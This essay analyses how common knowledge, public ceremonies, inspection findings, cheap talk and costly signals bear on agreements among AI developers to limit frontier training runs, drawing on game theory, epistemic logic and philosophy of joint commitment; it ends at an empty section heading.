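# Common Knowledge and Verification in Agreements among AI Developers

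## Why an agreement needs more than each party's knowledge

In philosophy and game theory, a group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This matters for agreements because people often keep their side only if they expect the others to keep theirs, and what the others do depends in turn on what they expect. Such expectations are hard to form in agreements to restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train their systems inside data centres that rivals cannot see into. Each party would have to rely on the others' word or on verification, the gathering and assessing of evidence on whether parties comply, and verification takes time.

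Several developers have said, more or less firmly, that they would slow down if the others did. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He began his reply with "I think so," according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. But AI company employees who signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" that summer said that no lab can risk slowing down alone, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

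### Knowing what the others know

Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, would each slow down if they were confident that the other two would. A learns from an engineer it hired away from B that B's leadership is willing, and an investor tells A the same about C. B and C learn about their rivals through back channels of their own. Every developer now knows that all three are willing. But A doesn't know whether B knows that A is willing. If B thinks A will race regardless, B will race too, and A will have slowed down for nothing, so A keeps racing. B and C reason the same way, so none of them slows down, even though each knows the others are willing.

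Some notation helps to show where this goes wrong. Logicians write $K_A\,p$ for "A knows that p". Knowledge in this sense implies truth, so nobody can know that a rival is restraining itself when it is not. A fact is *mutual knowledge* among the three developers when each of them knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. With E for "everyone knows":

$$E\,p = K_A\,p \wedge K_B\,p \wedge K_C\,p$$

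Applying E twice gives $E^2 p$: everyone knows that everyone knows p. This includes $K_A K_B\,p$ (A knows that B knows it), $K_B K_C\,p$ and every other such pairing. *Common knowledge*, written $C\,p$, is the whole series:

$$C\,p = E\,p \wedge E^2 p \wedge E^3 p \wedge \dots$$

(The operator C is unrelated to developer C, who appears in formulas only as a subscript.) Apart from the notation, these definitions come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). Because knowledge implies truth, each level of the series implies the levels below it, so if one level fails, every level above it fails too.

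Let w stand for "all three developers are willing". In the story $E\,w$ holds and $E^2 w$ fails, since A does not know that B knows of A's willingness. A go-between could try to repair this by visiting each developer privately and telling it that the other two know w. That would establish $E^2 w$. But A would then wonder whether B had received a visit too. If not, B may still suppose that A is in the dark about what B knows, and expect A to race. Another round of private visits adds another level and leaves the same doubt one level further up. (The coordinated attack problem, in which two generals try to fix an hour for battle through messengers who may not get through, is a close relative.)

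Geurts (2024) gives an everyday example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she addresses one message to both men, her visit becomes common ground.

The levels in such a chain matter because action depends on expectations, as in Thomas Schelling's example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Robert should go to the second floor only if he has a high enough expectation that Liz will go there. Liz will go only if she has a high enough expectation that Robert will, so Robert needs an expectation about her expectation, and so on. Common knowledge that both will go to the second floor would give each of them a decisive reason to go. It is therefore sufficient, but something weaker might be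 too. The philosopher David Lewis, who published the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, took the infinitely many levels to be reasons for belief that people have available. On his account, people can have common knowledge even if nobody follows the chain past the third or fourth link.

### Two games for three developers

Now suppose A, B and C agree not to start any training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a stated size. An inspectorate checks on them and from time to time issues *findings*, each stating whether a developer complied during a given period.

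Whether common knowledge would help the developers depends on what each stands to gain. Two sets of payoffs, in arbitrary units, cover the main possibilities. "Advancing" means starting a run above the limit.

| A developer's choice | The other two | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| Restrain | At least one advances | 0 | 0 |
| Advance | Both restrain | 2 | 4 |
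| Advance | At least one advances | 2 | 1 |

In an *assurance game*, each party prefers to restrain itself if it is confident enough that the others will. If A assigns probability q to both rivals restraining themselves, restraint has an expected payoff of 3q and advancing has a payoff of 2, so A should restrain itself when q is above two thirds. If A judges its rivals separately and treats their choices as independent, it needs to be about 82% sure that each will restrain itself. In the back-channel story, suppose A thinks there is at most a 50% chance that B has heard of A's willingness, and assumes that an uninformed B will race. Then q is at most one half, restraint has an expected payoff of at most 1.5, and A advances.

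The assurance game has two *equilibria*, combinations of choices from which no party gains by changing its choice alone. Either all three developers restrain and earn 3 each, or all three advance and earn 2 each. Common knowledge that everyone will restrain is enough for them to reach the better outcome. A promise to restrain also has a fair chance of being believed, because a developer that advances earns 2 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by tricking them into restraint.

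In a *prisoner's dilemma* each party gains by advancing, whatever the others do, though all prefer joint restraint to a race. With the payoffs above, restraint is worth 3q on average and advancing is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1, so advancing is better by 1 at every value of q. Even if A were certain that B and C will restrain, and certain that they are certain of the same about A, it would still do better to start the run. A developer that means to advance also has a reason to promise restraint falsely, because it gets 4 if the others believe the promise and restrain, and 1 if they do not.

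David Hume's two farmers, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are in this position. Their corn ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later foresees that her neighbour will have no reason to return the favour once she has helped him. So she does not help him, he does not help her, and both lose part of their crop. She withholds her help because she knows what he stands to gain and that he will act on it, not because she lacks information.

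So the prisoner's dilemma also calls for deterrence. Suppose a developer that advances alone can expect the inspectorate to catch it and the others to respond, which lowers its payoff by 2 on average. Advancing alone now yields 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 from joint restraint, so restraint is the better choice for a developer that thinks the odds are better than even that both others will restrain. The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a kind of assurance game. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a developer that expects the others to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds the same pattern in a model of two rival states: enough monitoring can support cooperation, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium. The parties to even a well-policed agreement therefore still have to coordinate their expectations.

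### Which game the developers are in

Axios called the AI labs' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because whoever slows down alone risks defeat, but that risk is also present in an assurance game. Restraining while another developer advances has a payoff of 0 in both columns of the table. The games differ in what a developer gets by advancing while everyone else holds back, and the evidence on this is mixed, sometimes within a single document. Anthropic's conditional offer is one that a player in an assurance game would make. Yet the same essay describes the incentive to defect quietly as "enormous", because a developer that continues while the others pause could inherit the lead, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

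Whether developers race or pace themselves depends largely on how dangerous they think advancing is, for themselves and for everyone else. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm outpaces safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Among strategies that respond only to the current state of the race, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and the firms face the problem of the assurance game. The model assumes that firms consider only their own lost profits; if they also cared about the harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes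 a similar argument. It attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to those who favour racing towards artificial general intelligence, and disputes it because racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race.

The 0 for lone restraint can also be disputed, at least for a party that starts with a lead. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese labs, which are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. For three developers of roughly equal strength, 0 is probably about right.

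No developer can inspect a rival's payoffs, and a rival with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to talk as if it had those of an assurance game. Developers who rely on goodwill alone are therefore gambling that their rivals are in an assurance game. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems unwilling to take that gamble. He wrote in November 2026 that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story.

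### Companies, states or both

A, B and C may be companies. Semafor reported that Hassabis has proposed that an American standards body examine new models before launch. Under his proposal, the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. A, B and C may also be states. The main case in Gan's paper is Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, later pause, and let inspectors count each other's chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their capabilities to launch nuclear weapons, as perhaps the closest existing treaty.

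The more ambitious proposals need both kinds of party. Anthropic describes well-resourced labs in multiple countries stopping under the same conditions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower capability gains. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises his plan as starting with outside evaluators at Anthropic, moving on to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and ending with authoritarian governments.

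Who needs to know what depends on whether the parties are companies or states. A company that promises not to start a large training run can normally tell whether it has started one, but a state that makes the promise on behalf of its companies may not be able to tell, and could break the agreement without knowing it. The state has to find out what its own developers are doing before it can assure other parties about them.

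### Promised, kept so far, being kept now

Suppose A, B and C sign their agreement on 1 March at a ceremony they all attend. On 1 June the inspectorate publishes a finding that A complied through 30 April, and all three read and trust it. We can now distinguish three facts about A: that it made the promise, that it kept the promise through 30 April, and that it is keeping the promise today.

It is common knowledge that A made the promise, provided that what A said really was a promise. A writer in Lawfare took Anthropic's essay to mean that the company "is prepared to halt development" if its competitors verifiably do the same, but Anthropic said only that it *expects* it would. Some public statements contain no promise at all. In 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the employees' letter "helps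 establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination, but recognizing that need does not commit any company to slowing down.

If the finding is correct, it is also common knowledge on 1 June that A complied through 30 April. If the inspectors missed a violation, the three developers share a false belief, and publicizing the finding does not make that belief knowledge. Lewis later called his term "common knowledge" "unfortunate", because his analysis does not guarantee that what people commonly "know" is true.

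It is not common knowledge that A is complying on 1 June, because B and C do not know it. A could have started a forbidden run on 2 May. If $n$ stands for "A is complying now", $K_A\,n$ may well be true, but $K_B\,n$ and $K_C\,n$ are false, so $E\,n$ is false too. In the story of the back channels, everyone knew the relevant fact, but not everyone knew that everyone knew it. Here B and C do not know the fact itself, and they cannot learn it from a ceremony or a well-publicised report about April. A's actions in June cannot change the fact that it signed in March and complied in April, but its present compliance can change from day to day.

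On 1 June, B can only have an expectation about A, and the basis for it depends on the game. In the assurance game, B can reason from A's promise, because A gains nothing by breaking it while the others keep theirs. If A expects the others to keep their promises, it is probably keeping its own. In the prisoner's dilemma that reasoning fails, and B has to rely on A's fear of what the inspectorate will eventually report about June.

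## How a public event makes a fact common knowledge

David Lewis explained in his 1969 book, *Convention*, how a half-hour signing ceremony can produce common knowledge, which has infinitely many levels. The members of a group can share a situation that gives them reasons for belief at every level, which Lewis called a *basis* for common knowledge. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the basis is two people's agreement to meet at a certain place and time. The ceremony of 1 March, at which A, B and C signed in front of each other, is another basis.

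### Lewis's conditions

Let S be the state of affairs that A signed the agreement while B and C looked on, and let p be the fact that A has signed. (B's and C's signatures work the same way.) On Lewis's definition, which Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, quotes in full, S is a basis for common knowledge of p if S holds and meets three conditions:

1. Everyone in the group has reason to believe that S holds.
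2. S indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that S holds.
3. S indicates to everyone that p.

"S indicates p to B" means that if B had reason to believe S holds, B would *thereby* have reason to believe p. Without "thereby", as Vromen points out, S would indicate to B everything B has reason to believe anyway, even if it is unrelated to S.

Lewis also needed the parties to have reason to believe that they share standards of inference and background information closely enough for S to indicate the same things to all of them. From this he concluded that if S indicates to B both p and that C has reason to believe S, then S indicates to B that C has reason to believe p. He never proved that this step is valid, so Vromen treats it as an axiom. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden, in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), derived it from simpler assumptions. One of these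 is that whatever S indicates to B, B has reason to believe that S indicates to C as well.

With $R_B\,p$ for "B has reason to believe p", the levels now follow:

- B saw the ceremony, and the ceremony indicates p to B, so $R_B\,p$. The same goes for A and C.
- B saw C watching, so the ceremony indicates to B that C has reason to believe S. By the step above, it also indicates to B that C has reason to believe p. Hence $R_B R_C\,p$.
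- "C has reason to believe p" is now one more thing that the ceremony indicates to everyone. Putting it in the place of p and repeating the argument gives $R_A R_B R_C\,p$, and so on for as long as anyone cares to continue.

The ceremony generates all the levels of knowledge at once, in the sense that nobody has to see or hear anything new to get from one level to the next. Everything the argument relies on has happened by the time A finishes signing.

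Suppose that A signs alone in its office and emails a scan to B and C separately, as Betty did with her message to Fred and Barney. Both emails arrive, so $R_B\,p$ and $R_C\,p$ hold, but $R_B R_C\,p$ fails. Choosing a different S does not make the emails fit Lewis's definition. If S is "A has emailed B", C has no reason to believe it. If S is "A has emailed both", neither B nor C has reason to believe it.

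Lewis required a single state of affairs to support every level. Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, argues that this is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because different parties might have different good reasons at different levels. This matters if the parties cannot all meet in one room, though a shared event remains the simplest to arrange.

### Emails and a ceremony in five states

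Lewis's conditions explain where common knowledge comes from. To check whether a group has it, a model from game theory is easier to use. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, characterised common knowledge by what each party is unable to tell apart. The model starts from a list of the states the world might be in. For A's signature, five are enough:

1. A has not signed.
2. A has signed, and neither B nor C has seen the signature.
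3. A has signed, and only B has seen it.
4. A has signed, and only C has seen it.
5. A has signed, and both have seen it.

For each party, we group the states it cannot tell apart into cells. These cells make up the party's *information partition*, and the party knows a fact if the fact holds in every state of the cell that contains the actual state. In the email case, suppose that an email may not arrive and that A gets no receipt. In the ceremony case, "seeing" means being in the room, and everyone in the room sees who else is there.

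| Developer | Cells with separate emails | Cells with a ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| A | {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5} | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} |
| B | {1, 2, 4}, {3, 5} | {1, 2, 4}, {3}, {5} |
| C | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} | {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5} |

Suppose the true state is 5. With separate emails, B's cell is {3, 5} and C's is {4, 5}. A has signed in all of these states, so B and C both know that A has signed. A knows this too, so $E\,p$ holds. But B cannot rule out state 3, in which C has received nothing. In state 3, C's cell is {1, 2, 3}, which includes the state where A never signed. B therefore does not know that C knows that A has signed.

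We can test for common knowledge by starting at the true state and moving repeatedly, each time to any state that some party cannot tell apart from the current one. The states reachable this way form a cell of what Aumann called the *meet* of the partitions. A fact p is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout that cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives the proof. A path of two moves to a state where p is false means that B thinks it possible that C thinks it possible that p is false, which contradicts $E^2 p$. In the same way, a path of ten moves to such a state contradicts $E^{10} p$.

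With separate emails, B's uncertainty leads from state 5 to state 3, and C's leads from state 3 to state 1. The cell contains all five states, so A's signature is not common knowledge. Delivery receipts would let A tell all five states apart, but A's signature would still not be common knowledge, because the path from 5 to 1 depends only on B's and C's uncertainty. With a ceremony, all three parties have {5} as a cell, so no path leads out of state 5, and A's signature is common knowledge.

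Aumann's title refers to his theorem about people with the same prior probabilities. If their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. So if B and C have the same priors, it cannot be common knowledge between them that B puts the chance of A's compliance at 90% and C puts it at 60%.

### Self-evident events

In the ceremony column, everyone knows that {5} has happened whenever it happens. In the email column, the only event containing state 5 with this property is the trivial event that includes all five states. Game theorists call an event with this property a *public event*, or a self-evident one. If F is such an event, then F and $E\,F$ hold in exactly the same states. Applying E to both shows that $E^2 F$ also holds in those states, and repeating the step shows the same for $E^3 F$ and every later level. A public event is therefore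 common knowledge whenever it occurs, and so is anything that it implies.

The converse is true too. If p is common knowledge, then everyone knows that it is, so "p is common knowledge" describes a self-evident event that implies p. Hence a fact is common knowledge exactly where some self-evident event implies it. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Jon Barwise took this circularity as the definition: the parties are in a situation in which they have seen A sign and know that they are in that very situation. Formally, common knowledge of p is the weakest proposition X that satisfies

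$$X = E(p \wedge X)$$

which makes it a *fixed point*, something that the operation on the right-hand side leaves unchanged. ("Weakest" is there because a contradiction satisfies the equation as well.)

The three accounts can be reconciled in the partition model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a typical basis in Lewis's sense is the cell of the meet that contains the true state, and the self-evident events are exactly the cells of the meet and their unions. Cubitt and Sugden, however, consider Lewis's and Aumann's accounts irreconcilable, partly because "indicates" has no counterpart in a partition. The partition model also assumes that everyone knows which states everyone else can tell apart. Lewis's account is probably more useful for drafting an agreement, because it lists the conditions the parties have to arrange.

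To make a fact common knowledge, a public event must, among other things, inform everyone at the same time. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so the parties cannot gain common knowledge one after another. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives the handshake as an example of a simultaneous event, since neither person can be shaking hands before the other is.

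The philosopher Harvey Lederman doubts that perception is ever exact enough for a public event to create common knowledge. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) discusses his example of two game-show contestants who look at a toy sailboat with a 300 cm mast. They win money if both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm, which it obviously is. But each contestant judges height with some margin of error, say 10 cm, and each knows this about the other. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to one of them, it may look 290 cm tall to the other, who would then think that it may look 280 cm tall to the first. After twenty such steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. Bozdag and Roy reply that this argument doesn't defeat Lewis's version of common knowledge, because a person can have reason to believe something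 without having ruled out the opposite.

The ceremony is among the easier cases, because seeing whether A signed hardly depends on fine measurement. The size of A's training run is much more like the height of the mast. If B and C each estimate the run's size from outside, with some error, both may be sure that it is below the limit without this being common knowledge.

### What an announcement removes

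Public announcement logic describes how a group's knowledge changes when everyone hears the same true statement. It adds the expression $[!p]\,\varphi$, read as "after a truthful public announcement of p, φ holds". Evaluating this expression means deleting every state in which p is false, for all parties at once, and checking φ in the states that are left.

In the example with separate emails, after both are delivered, a chair whom everyone trusts says on a conference call with all three developers that A has signed. The announcement eliminates state 1. B's cells shrink to {2, 4} and {3, 5}, C's shrink to {2, 3} and {4, 5}, and A is left with {2, 3, 4, 5}. One can still reach every remaining state from state 5, so the parties are as unsure as before about who got which email. But A has signed in all the remaining states, so its signature is now common knowledge.

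All three knew that A had signed before the chair told them. The call ruled out a possibility that B thought C might still be taking seriously, and C thought the same of B. Separate phone calls to B and C, like the go-between's private visits, would have left a doubt of this kind.

The muddy children puzzle works on the same principle. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead but their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, a fact we can call $p$, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows the state of their own forehead. If two are muddy, both answer no the first time. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered yes, so both answer yes the second time. Both had seen mud before their father spoke, but neither knew that the other had. Fagin and colleagues show that with $k$ muddy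 children, $E^{k-1} p$ holds before he speaks but $E^k p$ does not. His announcement makes $p$ common knowledge, $C\,p$.

A truthful public announcement always makes a plain fact, such as a signature, common knowledge. It may not do so for a statement about what people know. For example, "A has signed, but B doesn't know it" may be true when the chair says it to all three, but it then becomes false because B has just learned that A signed.

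### How a ceremony can fail

*A party misses it.* Suppose C's delegate is stuck at the airport and only B watches A sign. This is state 3 in the ceremony column. The signature is common knowledge between A and B, but not among all three, because C can't rule out that A never signed. A less obvious failure occurs when C follows the ceremony by video link and nobody in the room can see whether the link is working. C then has reason to believe that A signed, but B can't tell from the ceremony whether C has that reason, so in the model this is equivalent to C receiving an email.

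*The text reads differently in two languages.* Suppose that the English text forbids training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, but an error in the Chinese text makes the limit $10^{27}$. B reads the English and C reads the Chinese. Everyone saw the signing and saw the others see it, but the ceremony indicates one promise to B and another to C, and each wrongly assumes that the other understood the same promise. Both readings still forbid runs above $10^{27}$, and B has reason to believe that C believes at least that much. But B's reason depends on a mistake about what C read, so this is common belief at best.

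*There is a private side agreement.* Suppose A and B have agreed behind C's back that B will overlook one large run. A's signature is still common knowledge, but C is wrong to infer that A has accepted the limit without exceptions. Even if no side deal exists, that fact can fail to be common knowledge. Suppose state 5 has two versions, one with a side deal and one without, which A and B can tell apart but C cannot. In the version without a deal, A and B know that there is none, but C does not. C would need some reason beyond the ceremony to rule out a deal.

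*The parties disagree about what the signal means.* B thinks a chief executive's signature binds the company, while C thinks it binds nobody until the board has voted. They therefore lack the shared standards that Lewis relied on. Common knowledge also fails if one party merely suspects a disagreement. Suppose that B and C both take the signature as binding, but B suspects that C does not. Let $p$ now stand for "A is bound". Then $R_B\,p$ and $R_C\,p$ hold, but $R_B R_C\,p$ fails. The parties reach only the first level, although they all attended the ceremony and understood it in the same way.

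### Knowing what a party's moves mean

What others can infer from a party's action often depends on the rule the party is following. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) illustrates this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Call the players Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann sees that Bob holds a 1 and that Carol holds a 2, which is playable only after the 1. Ann gives Carol a hint about the 2 and says nothing to Bob. If Bob knows that Ann hints in this way only when he holds a 1, he can infer that he has one and play it. If he does not know her strategy, he can infer nothing about his own card from the hint to Carol. Ann can safely rely on the move only if she knows that Bob knows her strategy.

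The paper's main result on common knowledge concerns a *consensus problem*, in which two agents have to settle on a common value. One agent starts with 0 and the other with 1, and they exchange these values over a reliable channel, which makes the inputs common knowledge. The first agent then chooses either the smaller or the larger value as its output. It does not announce its choice, and the second agent cannot see it. Suppose it chooses the smaller value, 0. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that this outcome is common knowledge if and only if the first agent's strategy is common knowledge.

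The proof identifies the first level at which knowledge of the strategy fails. If the second agent does not know the strategy, it cannot rule out the output 1. If the second agent knows the strategy but the first agent does not know this, the first agent cannot rule out that the second is unsure of the output. The same argument applies at every later level, so if knowledge of the strategy fails at any level, the outcome is not common knowledge.

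The result depends on the choice being hidden. If both agents could watch the choice, the strategy would not matter, so the theorem is not needed to explain how a public signature becomes common knowledge. But developers hide most of what they do after signing, and the theorem applies to those actions. Suppose everyone can see that B and C have paused, but A's response takes place inside its data centres. Until somebody observes that response, it can be common knowledge only if A's rule for responding is common knowledge too. A developer that publicly declares that it will pause if the others do is, in effect, trying to make its rule common knowledge.

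### Words and sincerity

The father in the muddy children puzzle can make his statement common knowledge because the children know that he is telling the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* state this assumption explicitly for a version of the puzzle in which a cook tells diners that at least one of them has sauce on their face. If the cook might be lying, he can create at most common belief.

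Developers who promise restraint are seldom in the father's position. We can split state 5 of the ceremony into two versions, one in which A intends to keep its word and one in which it does not. A can tell them apart, but B and C see the same signing in both, so both versions belong to the same cell of the meet. When A says "we will not start a run above the limit", B and C can rule out the states in which A did not say this. They have to keep the states in which A said it without meaning it, unless they have another reason to rule those out. A promise that A could make just as easily without meaning it (*cheap talk*, in game theory) may not give them one.

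## How declarations become a joint commitment

B and C may be unable to tell whether A meant what it signed on 1 March, but the signature can still change what A owes them. If A had merely predicted that it would not start a large run, a run in June would only make the prediction false. If A has committed itself together with B and C, the run would also give them grounds to reproach it. The philosophers Margaret Gilbert and Michael Bratman have rival accounts of acting together, which differ on whether A can later withdraw by itself.

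### What the parties owe one another

In the basic case described in Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), people create a *joint commitment* when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, in conditions of common knowledge. A ceremony that everyone attends can supply those conditions, but separate emails cannot.

In Gilbert's example, José and Marta are walking to the bank together when José stops halfway. Marta has the standing to demand that he go on and to rebuke him for stopping, but a bystander does not. For Gilbert, saying that Marta has this standing is the same as saying that José owes it to her to keep walking. She has it because she is a co-author of the commitment, since she and José together determined what each of them ought to do.

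This "ought" is not a moral one. Accomplices in a crime owe each other their parts in it too, on Gilbert's account, though morality may forbid them to perform those parts. Nor does the commitment depend on what the parties privately want. Marta may plan to pick a quarrel halfway so that they never reach the bank, and José may plan to complain about his knee. Reaching the bank is still their collective goal. In the same way, A can be a party to the agreement while planning to break it. B and C can therefore know that A is committed without knowing that it intends to comply. (A developer that only pretended to be ready to be bound is a harder case. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, assumes that the readiness people express is real, and a ceremony makes only its expression common knowledge.)

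Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, tries to do without a special kind of commitment. He starts from the ordinary intentions by which a person plans ahead, and gives five conditions that are together enough for two people to share an intention. Applied to the three developers, they are:

1. Each intends that all three restrain themselves.
2. Each intends this to come about partly through the others' intentions, and not, for example, through sabotage of their data centres.
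3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to one another.
4. Each one's intention will persist if, and only if, the others' intentions do, other things being equal.
5. All this is largely out in the open.

The list does not include obligations. Bratman imagines a string quartet whose members insist that they owe each other nothing but can still play together. Obligations are common in shared activities, he says, but they come from other sources, such as a promise, or one person deliberately encouraging another to rely on them.

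Suppose that in June A decides it no longer wants the limit. On Gilbert's account, A can break the commitment but cannot cancel it without B's and C's agreement. Until they agree, they have standing to demand that A stop its run. On Bratman's account, A's change of mind removes one of the intentions that made up the shared intention, and the fourth condition means that B's and C's intentions will normally lapse as well. A has wronged them only if it gave them a promise or an assurance, which it did on 1 March. So for a signed agreement, the two accounts have much the same implications, but for different reasons.

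Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts differ when developers slow down in parallel and sign nothing. Bratman gives the example of two duet singers who each state publicly that they may change their minds, and he sees no obligation between them. Gilbert replies that the singers do have obligations and have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had none. This dispute is a reason to write the terms of exit into the agreement. Gilbert holds that no party may withdraw alone unless the parties have a special understanding to the contrary, and a clause that lets a party leave after three months' notice would be such an understanding. Some philosophers find this rule too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes an alternative in which each party may revise the plan alone when circumstances change, and the others have to accept the revision unless they think that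 party has made a mistake. A developer that saw an outsider about to overtake all three would probably appeal to a view like this.

On either account, B and C can respond to A's withdrawal only if they know about it. If A starts its run secretly, B and C keep restraining themselves. On Gilbert's account they then have a right to complain that they don't use, and on Bratman's they still have intentions that ought to have lapsed.

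### When to believe a declaration

B and C would therefore like to judge in advance whether A will do what it says. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, suggest two tests for a costless statement of intent. A message is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants to be believed only when telling the truth. It is *self-committing* if being believed would give the speaker a reason to carry it out. If Susan and Roberto only want to eat together, and she tells him which restaurant she is going to, her message passes both tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will restrain myself" fails both. A wants B and C to believe it whatever A plans to do, and even if they believe it, A gains by advancing.

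In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann drew attention to a game in which a message passes only one of the tests. Farrell and Rabin present it as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8 for having the rabbits to herself. Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis does best to keep her word, since 9 is more than 8. But if Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, since 8 is more than 7, so she would say "stag" either way. Aumann concluded that the hunters learn nothing about what either will do from agreeing to hunt stag, even though neither would gain by breaking the agreement if the other kept it.

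Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of this argument but suspect that talk "will do a good deal" to get the hunters to hunt the stag. They think people start with the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. If Artemis expects Calliope to believe her, she has every reason to do what she said. Both positions are internally consistent, and which one describes real people depends on what they expect of each other.

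Aumann's argument does not apply to the assurance game from the beginning of the report, because a developer that advances gets 2 whatever the others do. But a developer that advances while its rivals restrain themselves could well take some of their customers. Suppose it then gets 2.5. Restraint is still the best reply to restraint, but A now has to be more than 80% confident that both rivals will restrain themselves, up from two thirds. A also wants them to restrain themselves even if it plans to advance. Suppose that all three developers declare that they will restrain themselves. If B follows Aumann's reasoning, it concludes that A would have said this whatever it planned to do, and its confidence does not change. If B was 70% confident before, it advances. If B follows Farrell and Rabin's reasoning, it concludes that A expects to be believed and therefore does better by restraining itself,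 for 3 instead of 2.5. B's confidence may then rise above 80%.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, who played games of Aumann's kind in pairs for small sums. Without messages, they chose the cooperative move, the equivalent of hunting stag, 29% to 40% of the time, depending on the payoffs. In other sessions, one player in each pair first sent a written message stating their intended move. Almost all these messages promised the cooperative move, and after such a promise both players made it in 282 of 315 cases. In a prisoner's dilemma, most senders also promised cooperation, but only about one in ten kept the promise.

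When senders had to fix their move before writing the message, behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction. A declaration about a run therefore deserves more trust if developer A makes it before deciding on the run than after scheduling it, and developer B would be wise to find out which is the case.

Even a small temptation may make declarations much less reliable. Charness reports an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players announced their intentions. After both had announced the cooperative move, players made it only 50% of the time in a game where a defector gained from the other's cooperation, compared with 96% in a game without that gain. In the developers' payoffs, that gain is the difference between 2.5 and 2. The experiment is weak evidence of what three companies would do with billions at stake, because the players were students playing in pairs for about ten dollars.

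### Signals that cost something

A developer whose words do not convince others can try an expensive act instead. Farrell and Rabin mention the economist Michael Spence's idea that a job applicant may get extra education to convince an employer of their ability. This works because a less able applicant would not be willing to get as much.

Expense alone does not make a signal convincing. Suppose B and C don't know whether A has the payoffs of the original assurance game or those of the prisoner's dilemma, and will race unless A can convince them to hold back. A offers to publicly give away a large sum of money. If A has the assurance payoffs, convincing them raises its payoff from 2 to 3, so the gift is worth making if it costs less than 1. If A has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it plans to advance while they hold back, which would raise its payoff from 1 to 4, so the gift is worth making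 if it costs less than 3. An insincere developer would therefore make any gift that a sincere one would.

A signal is more useful if sending it hurts a developer that intends to advance more than one that intends to restrain itself. Suppose A hands most of its chips to a custodian for the duration of the agreement, which lowers its payoff by 0.5 if it restrains itself and by 2.5 if it tries to advance without them. If the others hold back, a developer with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma now gets 2.5 from restraint and 1.5 from advancing. B and C no longer need to know which kind of developer A is, but they do need to know that A has no other chips hidden and that the custodian still has the ones it received. This replaces a question about A's intentions with one that inspectors can investigate.

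### "I will if you will"

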